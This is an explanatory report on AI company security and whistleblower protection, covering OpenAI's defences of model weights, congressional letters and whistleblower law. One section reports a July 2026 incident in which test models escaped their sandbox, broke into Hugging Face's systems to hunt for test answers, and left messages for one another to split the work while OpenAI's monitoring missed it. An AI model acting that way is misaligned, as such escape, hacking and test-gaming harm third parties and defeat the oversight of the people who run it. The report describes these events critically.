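The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study help show how serious such a failure would be. Each is defined by the attackers it could probably stop. Level 2 means applying good industry practice thoroughly and keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and criminal gangs. It requires the company to reduce the number of people with access, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and hire outside experts to test whether an employee could steal the weights. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments, but RAND considered it out of reach in 2024.

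If Saunders was right, OpenAI fell short of Level 3 while he worked there. But RAND did not grade OpenAI or any other company, so its study cannot confirm that the flaws existed.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives a more recent and encouraging estimate, placing the security of leading AI companies at roughly Level 3. If that is correct, they now meet a standard designed to stop theft by an employee, but not by the foreign governments that most worried Saunders. This is an outsider's estimate for the whole industry, and the companies do not publish their levels.

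### OpenAI's account of its defenses

On June 5, 2024, before Saunders testified, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which outlines how it secures the supercomputers that train its models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the protections it listed for unreleased weights included approval by several people before anyone gets access, private network connections, limits on outgoing data and undisclosed detection methods. Teams inside and outside the company tested these controls by simulating attacks. Limits on outgoing data are especially useful because a leading model's weights can fill terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed over a slow or closely watched connection.

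These are sensible defenses against the theft Saunders described, but they do not refute him. OpenAI published the list almost four months after he left, and even good controls can have flaws that let people get around them. Knight said OpenAI had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT, but it could have done so and still put researchers' convenience ahead of security when the two conflicted.

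On July 22, 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI would prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, and whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). Bourgeois had in effect answered yes to the second question earlier that month, when she thanked Aschenbrenner for his concerns. OpenAI's later publications give more detail on preventing theft.

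In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in safeguards against insider threats, including protection for unreleased weights. In its security plan that year for partnerships with foreign governments, it also promised continuous oversight of all staff with access to its models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, lists encryption of stored and transmitted weights, approval by several people and detailed logs of access. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, so regulators now have a reason to check its claims. According to SiliconANGLE, the company announced further steps in August 2026 to keep hackers from stealing Astra, with an emphasis on encrypting its weights.

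OpenAI's stated controls have grown stricter each year, and they address the right problem. But it has not published an outside test of whether one of its engineers could still steal a model.

### The model that got out of its test

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of its models in a different way. It was testing how well several of them could hack, and had reduced some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they found a way out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Separate copies of the models, which were supposed to work alone, left messages for one another and divided up the work, though some refused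 to join in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on July 21 the company admitted that its models were responsible. One of its teams had seen signs of the same behavior in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI had not used its system for monitoring models' reasoning on this test. It later calculated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

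Saunders had warned that employees could steal a model's weights. In this incident, the models were trying to get test answers, and no employee had tried to take their weights. OpenAI could still shut down the model mainly responsible, encrypt it and cut off researchers' access to it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. The incident also does not show that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 years earlier, because the models used previously unknown flaws and searched for them with persistence and computing power that few employees could match.

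The incident does support his account of what OpenAI was unwilling to give up. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity," almost the words Saunders had used to explain why it resisted such measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, stronger isolation and fewer permanent access rights. The company estimated that monitoring alone would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI could evidently accept slower research for better security, but it took a break-in at another company to make it do so on this scale.

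Saunders also warned that AGI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own. Within two years of the hearing, OpenAI's models had done so, though the damage was limited.

### Had the model crossed OpenAI's own line?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model rated Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

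Several critics thought the July models had qualified. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (Nolan, 2026) that the main model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed based on a plain reading of the definition, but said the flaws might not have covered every level of severity. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating, but promised a technical report.

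In August OpenAI wrote that it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI then declared Astra, which had no part in the incident, the first model to pose a Critical risk. This implies that it had not rated the July research model Critical. The critics still have a good case, because Johnson's doubt about severity affects only one of the two routes to Critical, and these models planned and carried out a long attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's best response would be that Hugging Face was not well defended enough to count, since the attack began partly with passwords and keys that users had left exposed online. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company has since begun to rewrite the framework.

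### The letters from Congress

Twenty-nine members of the House of Representatives sent Altman 23 questions on August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They requested the logs and asked how OpenAI had rated the models, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how often its models had exceeded their authorized limits in the past year. OpenAI's long account, published two days after the members' deadline, answered some of the questions, including when the models got out and why the monitoring had missed them.

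Blumenthal was still not satisfied, and in a September 9 letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026) he cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 messages from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. He also questioned how independent the outside investigation had been. METR, where Saunders had worked after leaving OpenAI, carried it out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI set the terms and gave the two groups data from only one week. Blumenthal asked whether the company had withheld anything, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

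If that employee is right, the July break-in was the visible part of a longer problem, like the flaws Saunders said had stayed open for long periods. But the members of Congress were now asking about models escaping. Schatz and his colleagues had asked Altman two years earlier how OpenAI would stop someone from stealing a model, and neither letter repeated that question.

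## His case for protecting AI company whistleblowers

Saunders told the senators that if they wanted insiders to report problems in AI companies, they had to make it "safe and easy." According to Hendrix's transcript, when Blumenthal asked him to say more, Saunders said he had found on resigning that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. He said employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret.

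### The exit agreement

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, as they work. In May 2024 Vox reported that company documents let OpenAI cancel even vested equity if a departing employee did not sign a release of legal claims within 60 days. The release OpenAI then sent also required employees to promise never to criticize the company and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. In two cases Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign.

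Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise covered criticism based on facts already public. Because of the secrecy clause, former employees could not even explain their silence, and outsiders could not tell whether someone who left quietly had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million of vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

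Altman apologized within a day of the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week the company told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

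Saunders did not tell the senators whether he had signed. He left three months before the story broke and was criticizing OpenAI in public by June. By the time he testified, the company had given up the practice he described, though no law required it to. Bullock and Arnold note that another AI company could still put the same terms in its contracts.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency, and imposing such a contract can be enough to break the rule. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy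 protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

Under the first principle, a company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding "any vested economic benefit." The second would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The third would let employees raise concerns openly with the same bodies and the public, provided they protected trade secrets. The fourth would forbid retaliation against someone who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed."

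The fourth principle is the most contentious because it lets an employee decide that the proper channels have failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous reporting process existed, employees should use it first.

Saunders asked Congress for two things that companies could not provide. He wanted a government contact who would understand technical concerns and have some power to act on them, because employees did not know which part of government to approach. He also wanted legal protection for reporting a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society" as well as suspected lawbreaking.

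Mitchell said that she had to teach herself when whistleblowing would break a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that people could call with a hypothetical question, and suggested that companies cover the subject in training for new staff. For now, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a company with lawyers. Toner said legal advice might not help much, because most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. Few laws governed AI, so a dangerous practice often broke no law. An employee would have to guess whether the SEC would consider a safety problem enough of a financial matter to protect them.

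### An engineer reports weak security

Suppose an OpenAI engineer finds that hundreds of colleagues could copy a model's weights, a vulnerability like the one Saunders alleged. Her manager does nothing, so she reports it to a federal agency, and OpenAI fires her.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects only government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's general whistleblower statute covers private employees, and Bullock and Arnold consider it the most important protection available to people at leading AI companies. But it protects only reports of lawbreaking, and no law at the time clearly required an AI company to secure its model weights well. New York's law also covers reports of dangers, but it would not help an employee who works in California.

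A lawyer for an OpenAI employee who reported poor security might turn to securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, but OpenAI was private. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the Supreme Court extended this protection in 2014 to employees of a public company's contractors. The employee could therefore argue that OpenAI was a Microsoft contractor, but she would still have to connect poor security with fraud. If OpenAI had misled its own investors about security, the Dodd-Frank Act could protect a report to the SEC, but not one made only to an agency that understands AI. A separate law protects employees of federal contractors, but it helps only if her employer has a federal contract or grant.

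OpenAI might also sue her for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Her case might succeed on one of these theories, but she would have to choose one before making the call.

### The same case under California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the engineer made her discovery after that date, she would have a better case, though the result would depend on her job and the model.

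*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, gives its strongest whistleblower rights to a "covered employee," someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer on the security team should qualify, but a researcher who found the flaw while doing other work might not. A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

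She could report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk." The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work, including how it stores a model, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, but that would be hard to show for GPT-4 and much easier for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as a Critical cybersecurity risk. A fall in the value of OpenAI's shares after a theft would not count as damage.

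SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the law's other duties, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting safety disclosures only above this catastrophic threshold. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft "by internal or external parties." If OpenAI had promised that several people must approve access to the weights, and a covered employee found that hundreds of engineers could avoid that check, she could report the broken promise without having to predict any deaths.

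The framework duty applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so her report would have to be about a later model.

A company that breaks its framework now violates state law, so employees outside the covered group can report it under California's older statute. Toner had said that whistleblower protection needs other rules to go with it, and here a safety rule expanded what employees could report under an existing whistleblower law. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch call the rights for select employees "unprecedented," but think much will depend on how the state interprets the new law.

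Under SB 53, a whistleblower fired by OpenAI would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to directors. This meets part of the Right to Warn letter's second principle, but doesn't provide the independent organization the letter wanted to receive concerns.

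### The proposed federal law

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate on May 15, 2025, with Hawley among the original cosponsors. It would protect the engineer most directly because it covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability," defined as any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means." She would need only a reasonable belief that the lapse existed, not proof that the theft would endanger anyone or that the company had broken a law.

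A separate part of the bill applies the "substantial and specific danger" standard to other kinds of risk. Someone who had foreseen the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in would probably have needed that part, since the danger was that a model would attack other people's systems, not that anyone would steal it. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, which they say no comparable statute requires. A company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as proof that it had acted.

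The engineer would also have to choose the right agency. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. But in September 2024 the government's AI testing experts worked at the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. The bill might therefore not protect a report to the officials best able to understand it, although the term "federal authority" in SB 53 would include them. Congress could fix this by naming the expert contact that Saunders asked for.

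A whistleblower who won her case could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Nobody could make her sign these rights away or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

The last action BillTrack50 lists for the bill is its referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They wrote that the amendment added coverage for contractors, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains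 whistleblower provisions.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and there was still no federal law specifically for private-sector employees who report AI dangers.

### How much should employees be free to reveal?

The bill's supporters want it to do more for people who have not yet decided to speak. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it would not punish a company for writing one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. They want a ban modeled on the SEC's rule, under which one company paid $18 million.

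They also want the bill to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation. The bill doesn't mention equity, though OpenAI's exit agreement relied on the threat of losing it. Many employees of private AI companies can sell their shares only in sales the company arranges, and a court might consider the shares too speculative to value. Gitau and colleagues would also protect visa holders, reports of violations of state AI laws, and researchers at outside testing groups, who may see a company's failures without working for it. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends covering companies that break their own safety and security protocols, which SB 53 already does in part.

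Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor without penalty. They approve of the bill protecting only reports made inside the company or to the government, though this leaves out reports to journalists and watchdog groups. SB 53 also limits disclosure by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and requiring state officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on.

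Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The engineer's case shows the risk, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help thieves, while officials could privately press OpenAI to fix it. Secrecy is harder to defend when an employee wants to reveal that a company cut short its safety tests, because the public could judge that complaint without learning how to build or steal anything.

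### Three dismissals in October 2026

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, the three published an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

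OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no further details. It had also accused Aschenbrenner of mishandling information when it fired him in 2024, and he too denied it.

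In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give three quite different accounts. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote on X that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with the group. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing its policies during it.

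Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behavior. The three wrote that he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. On X he went further than the letter, accusing OpenAI of firing them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

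Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The IT department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had hurt their work. They had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

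Both sides agree that OpenAI fired them and that the stated reason was how they handled information. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three broke them, and whether their views on safety played any part. OpenAI has not published the policies or its findings, and the three have not published the messages. Balesni's account of senior support should be fairly easy to check, because the board members and executives he dealt with could confirm or deny it.

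Even if everything in the letter is true, whistleblower law might not help the fired employees. METR is a private nonprofit, so talking to it is not a protected report under either SB 53 or the federal bill, and the letter does not describe a report to any government authority. Safety concerns the employees raised with managers might qualify for protection, but they would have to show that those concerns contributed to the firings. The Right to Warn letter fits their situation better because its third principle would let employees take concerns to an independent expert organization if they protected trade secrets. The fired employees and OpenAI disagree about, among other things, whether they met that condition.

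The three asked OpenAI to keep its September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. They also asked it to write down how staff may work with them, because they believed the firings had left former colleagues afraid to do work that had been normal a month earlier.
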